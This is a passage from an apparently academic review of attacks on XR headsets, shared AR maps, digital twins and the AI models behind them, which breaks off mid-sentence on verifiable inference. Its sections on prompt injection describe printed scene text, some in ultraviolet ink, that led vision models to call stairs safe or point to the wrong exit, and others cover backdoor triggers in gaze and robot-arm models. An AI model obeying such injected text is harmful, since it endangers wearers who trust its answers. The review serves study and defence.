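Four small applications, built as demonstrations, show the consequences. A racing car that the player steers by moving the headset kept returning to the start. A virtual keyboard drifted up and down, so a user could easily hit the wrong key. A virtual wall that the user should have walked past stayed in front of the headset and hid a notice board. In the fourth, the wearer was the attacker and used snapback to carry a virtual bomb into an office where the game's rules did not allow it.

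The effect of the attack depends on what the tracking software does when it loses its position. Huang and colleagues simulated the attack on ORB-SLAM3, a popular open-source program, using a recorded walk of about four metres. Moderate constant errors in the IMU data put the final position 1.1 to 1.8 metres off, and larger ones caused snapback. With a more realistic model of the disturbance, based on HoloLens readings, smaller errors moved the path by up to half a metre before snapback occurred. In ILLIXR, an academic test system whose tracking software does not restart from zero, the error in the estimated position grew without limit, in some runs long after the disturbance had ended.

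The conditions favoured the attacker. Snapback did not occur when the headset stood still, or when the speaker played below about half its maximum volume. Nobody wore the headset, and the tone was audible, although loud rock music largely covered it. A technician would surely notice a stranger holding a speaker a hand's width from the headset. Someone who wants to cheat could easily hold the speaker there, so the bomb in the office is the most realistic of the four cases.

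Jiang and colleagues used ultrasound, which people cannot hear, and reached further. They tested five commercial devices: two Meta Quest 2 headsets with different software versions, a Quest 3, a PICO 4 Pro and a Google Cardboard (a simple phone holder). Twenty people took part in the user study, which covered walking, controlling a robot arm through an avatar, and dizziness.

In the walking experiment, ultrasound made the headset's estimated position slide backwards at about 0.25 metres a second. The attack worked from up to 2.2 metres away. At the best settings, it succeeded in 68 of 80 trials on four headsets. A person walking at 1.35 metres a second advances 1.1 metres a second in the virtual scene, and has to walk 2.76 metres to reach a target that appears 2.25 metres away. The safety boundary that should warn of the wall moves with the virtual scene. In 15 real walks, participants went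 an average of 0.60 metres past the edge of the safe zone.

In a separate test with ten volunteers, Jiang and colleagues used software to slow the virtual movement gradually. Only one person had noticed by the time it fell to 80% of the real speed. In the attack, participants walked an extra 0.60 metres on a 2.25-metre course, which puts the virtual movement at 79% of the real speed, very close to the level tested. They were also moving quickly towards a target in a headset that hid the real room, which may have made the change harder to notice. For safety, the researchers had them wear shielding, including ear-muffs, which may have muffled the sounds that help people keep their bearings.

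The robot arm experiment comes closest to the technician's situation. Volunteers moved a PICO controller in a straight line about half a metre from the ultrasonic speaker, and a small robot arm copied the movement. The arm's tip left its path in all 15 trials, by an average of 0.63 metres. The camera should have corrected this, but the false oscillation in the IMU data was close to zero each time the camera took a measurement. The filter therefore detected little error, and K fell, which weakened later corrections too.

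That displacement is about seven times as large as the offsets people tend to miss. When Jiang and colleagues used software to offset the virtual hand from the real one, two of ten volunteers noticed an offset of less than 9 centimetres. They also found a gentler attack setting that moved the controller's position by about 9 centimetres, but they do not report a trial in which someone steered the arm under it. A large unnoticed deviation of the arm therefore remains unproven, but a small one is quite plausible, and 9 centimetres is enough to ruin a weld or strike a hand.

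Some headsets have a magnetic sensor that measures the spacing between the two displays, which should match the distance between the wearer's eyes. In the dizziness experiment, an electromagnet near a Quest 2 changed the measured spacing by up to 10 millimetres, the full range of the setting, and made the picture shake. Fifteen people rated their dizziness at 1.67 on average, where 1 is mild and 2 is moderate. Jiang and colleagues give no ratings for the same people with a steady picture, and some people feel slightly dizzy in VR anyway.

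The two papers report different results for the Quest 3. Huang and colleagues found no clear response to sound in its motion sensors and suggest that the casing protects them. Jiang and colleagues disrupted the headset's position tracking in 15 of 20 trials. Huang and colleagues used an ordinary portable speaker and tried pitches at fairly wide intervals, while Jiang and colleagues used a dedicated ultrasonic speaker and looked for the narrow band in which each sensor resonates, which may well explain the difference. If so, a headset that passes a quick test can still fail against a better-equipped attacker.

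Neither attack requires access to the headset's software, but the attacker must know the headset model, practise on an identical device and get a speaker close to the wearer. In an office or factory, the attacker would usually be a visitor or an insider. The walking attack also depends on the wearer seeing only the virtual scene, so Jiang and colleagues leave out mixed-reality headsets, whose wearers could see the wall.

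As a defence, Jiang and colleagues added a vibrating module costing about a dollar to a headset. It vibrates when the IMU registers fast vertical movement, so a wearer whose head is still can feel that something is wrong. Five volunteers tried the headset with and without the module. With it, the average score for noticing the attack rose from 1.8 to 3.2 on a scale of 1 to 4, where 2 means the person reported a problem within five minutes and 3 within one minute. The vibration barely affected how immersive the experience felt. But the volunteers knew to look for something abnormal, and even a minute is too long for someone who can reach the wall in two seconds. The manufacturers had not replied to the team's reports when the paper was submitted.

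### False entries in a shared map

Sound disturbs one headset at a time, but a false entry in a shared map can reach everyone who views that location. Slocum and colleagues showed in 2023 and 2024 that an ordinary user could add false entries, or read other people's entries, without visiting the location. They attacked two Google services, Cloud Anchor and the Geospatial interface, and Mapillary, Meta's crowd-sourced street map.

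In a read attack, a competitor with a photograph of the plant might retrieve the notes the technician has pinned beside the robot arm. In a write attack, a saboteur might attach a "power off" label to a live machine. Both would have to join the application as users. Slocum and colleagues did not consider this difficult for Cloud Anchor, because apps often contain the service's access credentials and the codes for joining a session were easy to guess.

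Cloud Anchor works in small areas, such as a room, and lets every participant write to the shared map. The attacker points a phone at a photograph of the place, either printed or on a monitor. Slocum and colleagues tried this in six places, 16 times each, first with a photograph that matched the scene and then with objects added to either the photograph or the scene. In another version, the attacker placed a distinctive object, a marked sheet of paper with a spinner on it, beside the photograph and later in the victim's surroundings. The table gives the combined results for all six places.

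| Attack on Cloud Anchor | Matching scene | Objects added |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a hologram remotely | 76 of 96 (79%) | 56 of 96 (58%) |
| Writing a hologram remotely | 56 of 96 (58%) | 48 of 96 (50%) |
| Writing with a distinctive object | 78 of 96 (81%) | 73 of 96 (76%) |

Success rates varied widely between places. Nearly every attempt succeeded by a pool and at a barbecue area, but remote writing worked only once in 32 attempts in a garden, because the service found few flat surfaces there. Honest users had the same difficulty. Reading is easier than writing because the victim has already recorded the real place from many angles, and the attacker has to match only some of them. The distinctive object gives the attacker only loose control over when the hologram appears, since the hologram still appeared about half the time without the object.

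The Geospatial interface covers outdoor places around the world by comparing users' images with Google Street View. Ordinary users cannot change the map, so Slocum and colleagues tested only whether they could retrieve holograms from elsewhere. They placed 23 holograms around a campus, then went indoors and pointed a phone that reported false GPS coordinates at photographs of the sites on a monitor. At the best distance from the monitor they retrieved all 23, although they allowed more than one try for each. The success rate fell as the phone moved further away.

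Anyone can add pictures to Mapillary. Slocum and colleagues uploaded 15 image sequences with the coordinates of other places, and Mapillary accepted them all. It also accepted street pictures that they had edited to include a stop sign, and added the sign to its map. Mapillary had given permission for these tests and kept the false data away from other users. It had no public AR viewer, so the researchers built one with its open-source software to reconstruct what a future service might show. In this viewer, a sign saying that it was safe to dig appeared beside an underground gas line.

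These systems accepted false evidence of location because they required only images and coordinates. A server could compare an image with its map, but it could not distinguish a desk from a photograph of a desk. It also had to tolerate some mismatch because honest users see the same desk from different angles and in different light. Mapillary checked uploads for undesirable content, but not whether the pictures came from the stated place. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the companies put ease of participation ahead of security.

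The researchers played both attacker and victim, so the success rates measure how often a hologram appeared, not whether a construction worker would believe it. Slocum and colleagues reported their findings to Google and Meta. The rates apply to the services as they were in 2023 and 2024, so a company that wants to build on those services now should repeat the tests.

One defence against photographs passed off as real surroundings is to measure depth. A depth camera records the distance to each point in view, so a monitor registers as flat even when it shows a deep room. Slocum and colleagues trained a neural network on colour and depth images from a HoloLens 2 to detect whether the user was really there. They recorded 15 real scenes and photographs of those scenes on monitors, then trained the network on 12 scenes and tested it on the other three. It achieved 84% precision and 80% recall.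 Depending on which answer counts as positive, this recall means that the network misses a fifth of attacks or rejects a fifth of honest users. Either rate is too high for a service that people use all day, and three scenes are a small test.

Most phones also lack a suitable depth camera. The server has to trust the device that sends the depth images, and Slocum and colleagues assume that the app is unmodified. An attacker who can alter the app could send fake depth data along with the photograph.

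They suggest several other measures without testing them, such as letting only trusted users write to the map, or putting up printed codes at a site and changing them regularly. Restricting who can write suits the robot arm, because the plant's owner knows who works there, but it would defeat the purpose of a public map like Mapillary.

### Objects that people misjudge

Attackers can also alter what a headset shows. In 2019, Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy reported in *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick* that they had steered VR users to a chosen spot in a room without the users' knowledge. They first needed malicious software on the computer that ran the headset. The rest was fairly easy because the VR software kept the room's safety boundary in a plain text file, did not check the file for changes, and let unvetted programs alter the virtual scene. In 2025, *False Reality*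 reported moving people past the boundary using only sound.

Mixed-reality headsets make deception harder in one respect because the wearer can see the room, but many show it as a camera picture on a screen. *SwitchAR* (Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer, 2025) replaced this picture with a 3D reconstruction of the same room while people were wearing the headset. The method relies on change blindness, the tendency to miss even large changes while one's attention is elsewhere. None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed the manipulation that followed it. They still couldn't detect the switch when the test was repeated after they had been told there was a manipulation. An attacker would need a good model of the victim's room beforehand and control over the headset's entire picture, which would be difficult for an ordinary app to get.

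In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) assume a less powerful attacker. In their scenario, a helpful Apple Vision Pro app has become malicious, perhaps because its developer included a tampered software component. The app has the usual permissions to read the shape of the room and draw objects in it, and it does not need the camera images. The researchers wrote four such apps and tested them on 26 people, who believed they were evaluating the apps' usefulness.

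| Purpose of the app | What the attack drew | What the 26 participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Building with toy blocks | Copies of real blocks that opened an advertisement when touched | All touched a copy; 22 mistook at least one for a real block |
| Tidying a desk | Flowers on a bin, pens in a cup, fruit in a file tray | 22 gave up on the task with the bin, 17 on the cup and 7 on the tray |
| Shopping | Different logos, patterns and slogans on identical goods | 22 or 23 made choices influenced by the drawings, depending on the product |
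| Finding the way indoors | A wet-floor sign, a table and a stack of boxes | 23 walked around at least one; only 3 thought that the obstacles were real |

Wang, Yao and colleagues report success rates of 85 to 100%, but these rates measure different things. The 100% is the share of people who touched a copied block, including those who did so out of curiosity. Counting only the people who mistook a copy for a real block gives 85%. For the desk, 85% applies only to the bin, the most successful disguise. The 88% for the obstacles is the share of people who walked around them, although 20 of those 23 people knew the obstacles were virtual.

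The detours were reasonable. One participant thought that a virtual object might be hiding a real one, and stepping aside takes almost no effort. An attacker who wants to steer people would benefit equally whether they detoured out of caution or because they were deceived. The test area was only 8 metres long, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would go far out of their way to avoid a table that they know is not there.

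The shopping results are weaker evidence because nobody spent their own money and the goods in each pair were identical, so people could choose only by the price and the drawings. Still, some participants said they had let a drawing influence them even though they knew it was virtual.

More surprisingly, recognising the virtual flowers helped to hide the real bin. Eleven people could tell that the flowers were virtual but assumed that the whole flowerpot was too, so they never looked for a real bin underneath. On the plant floor, a fitter who recognises a virtual cover over a warning light might dismiss the light as virtual too.

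No participant's first explanation for the odd events was an attack. For example, seven people blamed a bug for the advertisements and seven thought the ads were part of the experiment. This is partly because the participants believed they were testing new apps, which people expect to have faults. There was also no comparison group that used the apps without an attack, although without one, few people would probably give up on a bin in plain sight. A technician who uses the same app every day would know better what is normal, but would also be more used to trusting it. Participants rated the usability of the shopping and navigation apps at about 80 out of 100, against about 70 for the other two, so an attack of this kind may not even prompt a complaint.

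The researchers made the copies of the blocks in advance and lined them up with the real scene by hand, but did not show how an attacker would take over an app. A real attacker would have to take over the app and also make and align the copies in rooms that nobody had prepared. Copying a particular toy block in an unknown room is difficult. An attack using a generic wet-floor sign requires much less knowledge of the room and is probably the easiest of the four to carry out in ordinary use.

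### Labels, drawing limits and cross-checks

The obvious defence against fake objects is to mark them as virtual. Wang, Yao and colleagues propose that the headset's operating system should record whether each object comes from the physical room or a particular app, and show this when it matters. This label would help people who mistake a copied block for a real one. It would have done little for the 20 people who walked around obstacles they already knew were virtual, or for the shoppers who liked a logo they knew was fake. In the case of the bin, the label would have to mark the flowers as virtual and make clear that the container under them is real.

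The design of such labels is also unsettled. Permanent markings spoil the experience, and 18 of the 26 participants preferred clear boundaries at work and looser ones for entertainment. *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* (Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic, 2025) proposes a method for testing whether visual cues keep people from later remembering virtual things as real. This is a different benefit from helping them decide correctly in the moment.

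heise online's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* also mentions a "reality button" that would hide all virtual content at once. This would expose the bin immediately, provided that the operating system, and not the app, controls the button. But people press such a button only when they suspect something, and in the experiment nobody suspected an attack. A plant could get around this by having the headset hide all overlays automatically whenever the fitter comes within reach of the arm.

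Limits on what apps may draw apply whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Wang, Yao and colleagues discuss an earlier system, Arya, which enforces rules on where and how apps place virtual content. Such rules cannot account for what the content means. Virtual flowers on a bin are harmless decoration in one app and sabotage in another, though both apps use the same drawing functions. In a factory, however, the owner knows where the emergency stop and warning lights are and can forbid every app to draw over them, although some useful labels would have to move slightly to one side.

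AI models might be able to judge the meaning of what a headset displays. According to heise online, a detector from Xiu and Gorlatova that combines image and text recognition caught almost 89% of the manipulations in an AR dataset. Their paper *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (2025) shows such manipulations on a Quest 3, using a miniature city. Wang, Yao and colleagues put the delay of current detection at around 9.6 seconds, which is fast enough to flag a false price before someone pays but too slow to stop someone reaching for a moving mechanical arm. An attacker may also be able to craft an image that fools the detector.

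Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore suggest that the operating system should ask users for confirmation before actions with serious consequences, much as phones ask before an app may use the camera. The technician might confirm the arm's target once before a long movement. Asking about every small movement would make the work impossible, and people would soon confirm without reading. They did not test the idea.

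None of these measures helps against a disturbed sensor, because the misplaced object is legitimate. A second source of evidence is the better defence here, as it was for the digital twin. Jiang and colleagues suggest training a model to recognise IMU readings that do not match the movement in the camera images, and Huang and colleagues suggest better filters in the sensor hardware or less predictable sampling times. Neither group tested these proposals on a headset.

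Cross-checking also needs a safe response to a mismatch. Headsets already compare their IMU with their cameras, and in *Siren Song* the mismatch seems to have triggered the reset that moved the virtual objects. It would be safer to hide the objects, show the real room and ignore the hand controller until the camera has confirmed its position. The robot arm would then stop instead of swinging sideways. An attacker with a speaker could still interrupt the work but could no longer move the arm.

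## Three ways an AI inference can be untrustworthy

AI models interpret sensor data before it reaches the technician, so the result can be wrong even when the sensors work perfectly. In a VR headset, infrared cameras film the user's face so that a model can copy the expression to the avatar, and other models recognise gestures from several sensors at once, as Jiang and colleagues describe. Gaze models estimate where the user is looking. Qayyum and colleagues also describe models that build 3D objects from 2D images. In a digital twin, models predict the physical counterpart's behaviour or compute conditions where no sensor fits.

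The newest models in these systems are large language models, used in assistants that answer questions about what the wearer's camera captures. Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Evil Vizier*, reviewed more than 95 papers on language models in XR. Some assistants wait for a question, while others start by themselves when a new object comes into view. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) also describes agents that carry out a wearer's request through software tools and connected devices.

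Anyone who relies on a model's output depends on three separate claims. Accuracy means the output is true. Robustness means it stays true when someone tampers with the model's input or training data. Computational integrity means the output came from running the stated model on the stated input.

If the cloud provider runs the promised model on the image the camera sent, and the model misses a hand near the gripper, the output is wrong even though computational integrity is perfect. The provider might instead secretly run a cheaper model that happens to locate the part in the gripper correctly. That output is accurate, but the technician has no reason to expect the cheaper model to work on the next image.

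A saboteur could also hold a photograph of an empty bench in front of the camera. The promised model would then correctly report that the image shows an empty bench, even if someone's hand was under the gripper. A better model might detect the edge of the photograph, but it could not find a hand that isn't in the image. Proving which model ran would not help either, because the proof would be valid whatever was in front of the camera.

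### How often a good model is wrong

A gesture recogniser that is right 99% of the time is likely to make at least one error in a shift if the technician gives 200 commands. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance of at least one error. The average is two errors per shift. Reducing the chance of any error in a shift to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 20,000 commands.

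In practice, errors are not independent. The same average of 99% could come from a recogniser that never fails for nine users out of ten but fails on every tenth command for the other, perhaps because that person wears thick gloves. That user would have about 20 errors in a shift, and none of the ten would experience 99% accuracy.

Differences between users can start with the sensors. In *Gazeify Then Voiceify* (2026), a study of selecting objects by gaze and voice, eye calibration error averaged 1.16 degrees across 23 participants, with a spread of 0.22 degrees. At two metres, the average error is about four centimetres, enough to select the wrong one of two neighbouring switches.

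Conditions of use also affect whether an inference can be trusted. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) reports that its smart-glasses assistant most often failed by misperceiving the scene or misunderstanding what the user wanted, especially in poor light or when the user's head moved quickly. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) argues that accuracy on laboratory images is not enough for glasses that assist people with limited sight. The wearer may capture only half a sign, stand too far away or have something in front of the camera, and may be unable to check the answer by eye.

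An AI inference can be untrustworthy because it omits something important. Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues showed the assistant on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses a bowl containing a metal spoon and no food, and asked how long to microwave the food. The assistant suggested one to two minutes and did not mention the spoon. It also gave instructions for washing a pile of dishes without mentioning the mobile phone in it. A Quest 3 application using OpenAI's GPT-4o warned about metal in the microwave but also missed the phone. Nobody had tampered with anything in these scenes. These are single examples from 2025, so they do not show how often such omissions happen, and Meta may have improved the assistant since.

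Models in digital twins can also be inaccurate without an attacker. *The Dark Side of Digital Twins* (2025) studies a twin of a Spanish water supply network whose consumption forecasts were off by 26% on average in normal operation. Lam and colleagues point out that the behaviour of models that keep learning after installation can change without anyone noticing. An accuracy figure from the acceptance test may therefore no longer apply a year later.

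### Inputs built to mislead

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. The simplest way to compute one, the fast gradient sign method, uses the formula

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, L measures how wrong the model's output is, and ∇L shows which way to change each input value to increase L. The method moves every value by the same small amount ε in its own direction.

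Small changes add up because models have many inputs. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 1,000 values, where each weight is plus or minus 0.05. Changing every value by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 0.5. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by only about 0.016, because they would mostly cancel out. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under a much smaller deliberate change.

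In *Securing Virtual Reality Experiences*, Kundu, Denton and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that detects cybersickness, the nausea and dizziness that VR causes in some people. The model reads eye and head movements and estimates the severity on four levels. The system then blurs part of the picture or narrows the field of view to make the user feel better. On recordings of 27 people, the best model was right 91% of the time. An attack called the fast gradient sign method reduced this to 52%, and the strongest of the three attacks they tried reduced it to 16%, which is worse than guessing.

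Thirty volunteers then rode a virtual roller coaster. Their average discomfort, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 1.89 without an attack and 4.89 with one. The paper's text gives a confidence interval of 2.12 to 2.69 for the attack condition, which excludes the average of 4.89 in its table, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The attacker also knew everything about the model and had access to both the headset's software and the cloud. Someone with that much access could simply switch off the blurring. It is more worrying that altered inputs computed for one type of model also worked on others. The strongest method reduced accuracy to between 37% and 49%, although the attacker knew nothing about the inner workings of the model under attack.

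The clearest evidence that accuracy and robustness are separate comes from a digital twin. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, trained four models to predict pressure and flow throughout a simulated heat exchanger of a kind relevant to nuclear reactors. Each model receives 102 values: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat at 100 points along the wall. On untouched data, the four models had almost the same error, between 1.3% and 1.5%. (The error is the size of the difference between the predicted and true fields, divided by the size of the true field.)

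The attacker could change only a few of the 102 values and had to keep them within realistic limits. A search program tried many combinations and kept those that made the prediction worse, which required no knowledge of how the model worked. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack raised the error above 30%.

| Model | 1 value changed | 3 values changed | 10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
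| MIMONet | 9% | 13% | 36% |
| NOMAD | 9% | 23% | 62% |
| S-DeepONet | 17% | 95% | 100% |
| POD-DeepONet | 25% | 25% | 30% |

Accuracy alone gives an engineer no real basis for choosing among these models, yet one of them fails almost every time an attacker changes three values. Random changes of the same size hardly ever made any of the models fail. POD-DeepONet reacts strongly to a single value, but it builds its output from a small set of basic patterns, which limits how wrong it can become.

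Roy and colleagues report in their abstract that changing fewer than 1% of the inputs raises the error to between 37% and 63%. One value out of 102 is just under 1%, but in their detailed results, changing a single value never raised the error above 40%, so the upper end of that range must come from attacks on more values. Still, an error of 30% would make a twin useless for judging safety margins.

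All the successful attacks on a single value passed a standard check that flags readings far from their usual average. A check that compares neighbouring points might do better, because the heat in this benchmark follows a smooth curve along the wall and an altered point could stand out. The experiment assumes that the attacker can already falsify sensor readings, and nobody has tried the attack on a working heat exchanger. In the Spanish water network's twin, similar methods raised the average forecast error from 26% to over 35%, a smaller change in a model that was less accurate to begin with.

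### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model by tampering with its training data. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes this from changing the model's parameters directly, which requires access to the model. A poisoner only has to get bad examples into the training data, which may be easy if a headset maker collects recordings from thousands of users or a plant buys demonstrations from another company.

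The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels some training examples, such as by marking a closed gripper "open". The evidence cited here is general rather than specific to XR. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for instance, tests label flipping on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. The attack tends to lower a model's overall accuracy, so a careful developer might notice it.

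A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to notice. The attacker adds a particular mark to a few training examples and labels them with a wrong answer. The model learns the normal task from the other examples, but it also learns to give the attacker's answer when the mark appears. Tests without the mark therefore don't reveal the backdoor.

*SecureGaze* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a model that estimates gaze from pictures of the whole face. The researchers digitally added a white square, the trigger, to some of the training pictures and labelled the faces in them as looking in one fixed direction. Four people then sat in front of a webcam and followed a red square around the corners of a monitor. The model followed their eyes when the trigger was absent, but when they wore a piece of white tape on the face, its output stayed within two degrees of the attacker's chosen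 direction on average, wherever they looked. A headset films each eye from close up instead of the whole face, so an attacker would need a different trigger.

The experiment closest to the technician's work used two real industrial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, trained models on demonstrations in which people steered the arms remotely. The technician's sessions could serve as similar training data. The models learned to sort screws by colour and to place items correctly on a tray. In five demonstrations, a tenth of the total, the researchers added an ordinary workshop object at the edge of the camera's view and changed the movement so that the arm dropped what it was lifting.

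The arms completed 8 to 10 of 10 runs correctly when the object was absent, depending on the arm and the task, and dropped the item in 8 to 10 of 10 runs when the object was present. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the poisoning does not harm normal performance, but they give no results for a model trained without it, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Ten runs per condition are also too few to measure a success rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the attack works on real machines, because an arm that normally completes its task would not drop the item that often by accident.

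### Instructions in the scenery

Assistants built on language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts an instruction into material that the model processes, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. On a headset or glasses, this material includes any text in front of the camera. The model receives the wearer's question together with the words on a poster, for example, and cannot reliably tell which it should follow.

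Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, printed instructions to AI models, placed them in real indoor settings and took more than 200 photographs through Meta smart glasses. They gave the photographs to 12 models. One instruction, placed near a staircase, was to answer that the way ahead was flat. Another, near an exit sign, was to give the opposite direction. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the false answer without attributing it to the text in the scene.

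The results below are for well-lit photographs taken within two metres. The second figure in each cell is the success rate with a text filter.

| Model | Stairs reported as safe | Wrong exit direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100%, then 15% | 100%, then 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88%, then 8% | 23%, then 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 54%, then 8% |
| GPT-4o | 62%, then 12% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 23%, then 4% | 0% |

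The abstract gives 60% as the highest success rate in real settings. This is probably an average over several tasks, because several of the results for individual tasks are 100%. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each task used about 26 photographs, too few for small differences between models to mean much.

The models still differ widely, with no simple pattern. Gemini 3 Flash never failed on the stairs but failed on more than half of the exits. The largest Qwen model was the most vulnerable overall, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. All 12 models are older than today's leading ones, so a company building an assistant on a newer model would have to run its own test.

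Distance was the attacker's main obstacle. For the largest Qwen model, the success rate across all tasks fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at two and a half metres, while dim light and an angled view made less difference. Li and colleagues also tried printing the text in a language the wearer cannot read, and in fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Either method could keep the wearer from noticing the instruction.

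Malicious software can inject text without anyone printing it. Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues tested XR-Objects, an open-source Google system that displays information about things in view. XR-Objects sends the language model a screenshot that includes virtual objects, so other software in the same app can add faint text for the model to read. In their demonstration, the added text changed the price of a drink to 9,999 dollars, and similar text made the system state that a product contained no allergens. Sending the unaltered camera image instead would stop this version of the attack, but not one that uses printed text. The researchers report examples but no success rates.

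### Whether people notice

A wrong output does less harm if the user rejects it. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 people wearing an Apple Vision Pro. Each had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines in a two-storey building would provide a cup soonest, weighing walking distance against queue length. The headset showed the machines either on a flat map or in an "X-ray" view, which drew them at their true positions behind the walls.

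In some trials, a simulated AI recommended a machine. Of every eight recommendations, five were the best choice, two were mediocre and one was the worst. The paper describes this as 75% accuracy because a mediocre choice earned half a point. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not how often.

With the X-ray view, participants followed an average of 1.41 of the three poor recommendations, against 0.72 with the map. Someone choosing at random would have followed 0.75. Participants also rejected good advice. Their median score with the X-ray view and the AI was 0.70, so many would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which would have scored 0.75. Their confidence was about the same in all conditions, so it did not reveal these mistakes.

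Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people using the X-ray view do not have to relate a map to the building. The X-ray task was harder, which partly explains the result. Without AI, the median score was 0.66 with the X-ray view and 0.88 with the map. Virtual people in the queues hid one another, and a machine just behind a wall looked close even when the route to it was long. People who cannot easily judge for themselves have more reason to rely on advice. Some participants also said that the realistic display made them trust the recommendations more, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the harder task.

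Interviews in *If I Can See You* (2026) suggest the same. Participants expected that advice from an AI companion visible in their surroundings would feel more like directions to follow than information to evaluate. These are predictions about their own behaviour, which are weaker evidence than a count of wrong choices.

The kind of error also affects whether people notice it. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) gave blind people, who were not wearing headsets, AI-written instructions for assembling and operating products. They usually noticed when an instruction belonged to a different step, and recovered by asking again. False details, such as steps in the wrong order, often left them stuck until they had corrected several steps. Some searched for parts that did not exist. A blind person asking smart glasses about a staircase would have even less chance to find a mistake by trial and error.

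### Keeping a wrong output from doing harm

Many models give a confidence score with each output, and software can ignore outputs below a threshold. Suppose a threshold rejects 5% of the technician's gestures and catches four-fifths of the errors. The error rate among accepted commands falls from 1% to about 0.2%, and the chance of at least one error in 200 accepted commands falls from 87% to about 34%, but the technician has to repeat about ten gestures per shift. The threshold offers much less protection against an attacker. As Roy and colleagues note, research on image recognition showed long ago that tiny alterations can make a model give a wrong output with high confidence.

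How well human confirmation works depends on what the person can see. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* recommends it for ambiguous requests, where it should work well because the user knows what they meant. If the question is whether the bench is clear, a technician who sees only the model's answer can do little to check it. Showing the camera image beside the answer would give the technician something to check it against. In Liu and colleagues' study, 22 of the 32 participants said that with the map they made their own choice before consulting the AI. A headset could enforce this order by hiding the recommendation until the technician has marked a target, at least for decisions that allow a few seconds. Liu and colleagues suggest measures that prompt people to think harder but did not test any.

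Automatic input checks have produced the best results so far. Li and colleagues' filter finds text in the image, has a language model score how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the suspicious ones before the assistant receives the image. It greatly reduced the attacks' success rates but did not eliminate them. The filter can also blur genuine text by mistake, such as a high-voltage warning, and so create the danger it was meant to prevent.

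Zhang, Zeng and colleagues' defence for the robot arms removes suspicious objects from the background of the camera image. With the trigger present, the arm completed the sorting task in all five runs. Their table also lists one successful attack in five, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect completion rate unless the arm dropped a screw and then picked it up again. Retraining the poisoned model on a small amount of clean data worked far worse. The attack still succeeded in three or four of five runs, and the arm never completed the task. On a small computer like one a factory might install beside the arm, the defence reduced output from 32 to 29 cycles in ten minutes. The paper calls this reduction negligible, though it would probably matter to a plant manager.

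These checks look for attacks of a known form. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger on the screw itself or on the arm would escape the background filter. Kundu and colleagues' detector for attacks on the cybersickness model was right about 90% of the time and brought the volunteers' discomfort back to normal, but they trained and tested it on the same three attack methods. When Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues had GPT-5 look for 14 malicious instructions and the resulting program code, it caught only six.

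Developers can also examine a model before they install it. Du and colleagues' method searches for a small change to the input that makes a gaze model give nearly the same answer for every face. If a very small change is enough, the model probably has a hidden trigger. The search takes about 12 minutes and found 199 of 200 tampered models, but it also flagged 5 of 40 clean ones. An attacker who designed the trigger to evade the search reduced detection accuracy from 92.5% to 67.5%, but had much poorer control over the model's output.

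Physical limits on the machine apply whatever caused the wrong command. A controller that caps the arm's speed, force and reach restricts the damage from both a misread gesture and a hidden trigger. But the poisoned arms stayed within such limits throughout, because opening the gripper is a normal movement and only the time and place were wrong. An arm that inserted a battery the wrong way round would also stay within them.

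The plant's owner could add limits that suit the task, such as letting the gripper open only above a tray. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues did not test such rules, but this one would have prevented the dropped screws. It would not stop the arm from putting a screw in the wrong tray. A scale under each tray might catch that mistake if the black and grey screws differ in weight.

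## Checking that a remote model was run as promised

Headsets send images and speech to servers that their users do not control, and the operators of those servers can save money by cheating. The simplest way, described by Qu, Sun and colleagues in *zkGPT*, is to run a smaller model than the one promised. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) adds storing the model's numbers at lower precision, skipping some of its layers, and returning an old answer to a similar request. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that someone who has broken into a server could also change the answers before they are sent. In the robot-arm system, the headset receives the position of the part in the gripper as a few numbers, which do not show which model produced them.

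A client can check computational integrity in three ways. The operator can supply a mathematical proof, the server's processor can certify the software it has loaded, or someone else can repeat the work.

### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, such as the secret data behind it. The secret here is usually the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which the operator wants to keep from competitors. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the parts of such a proof, which fit together in five steps:

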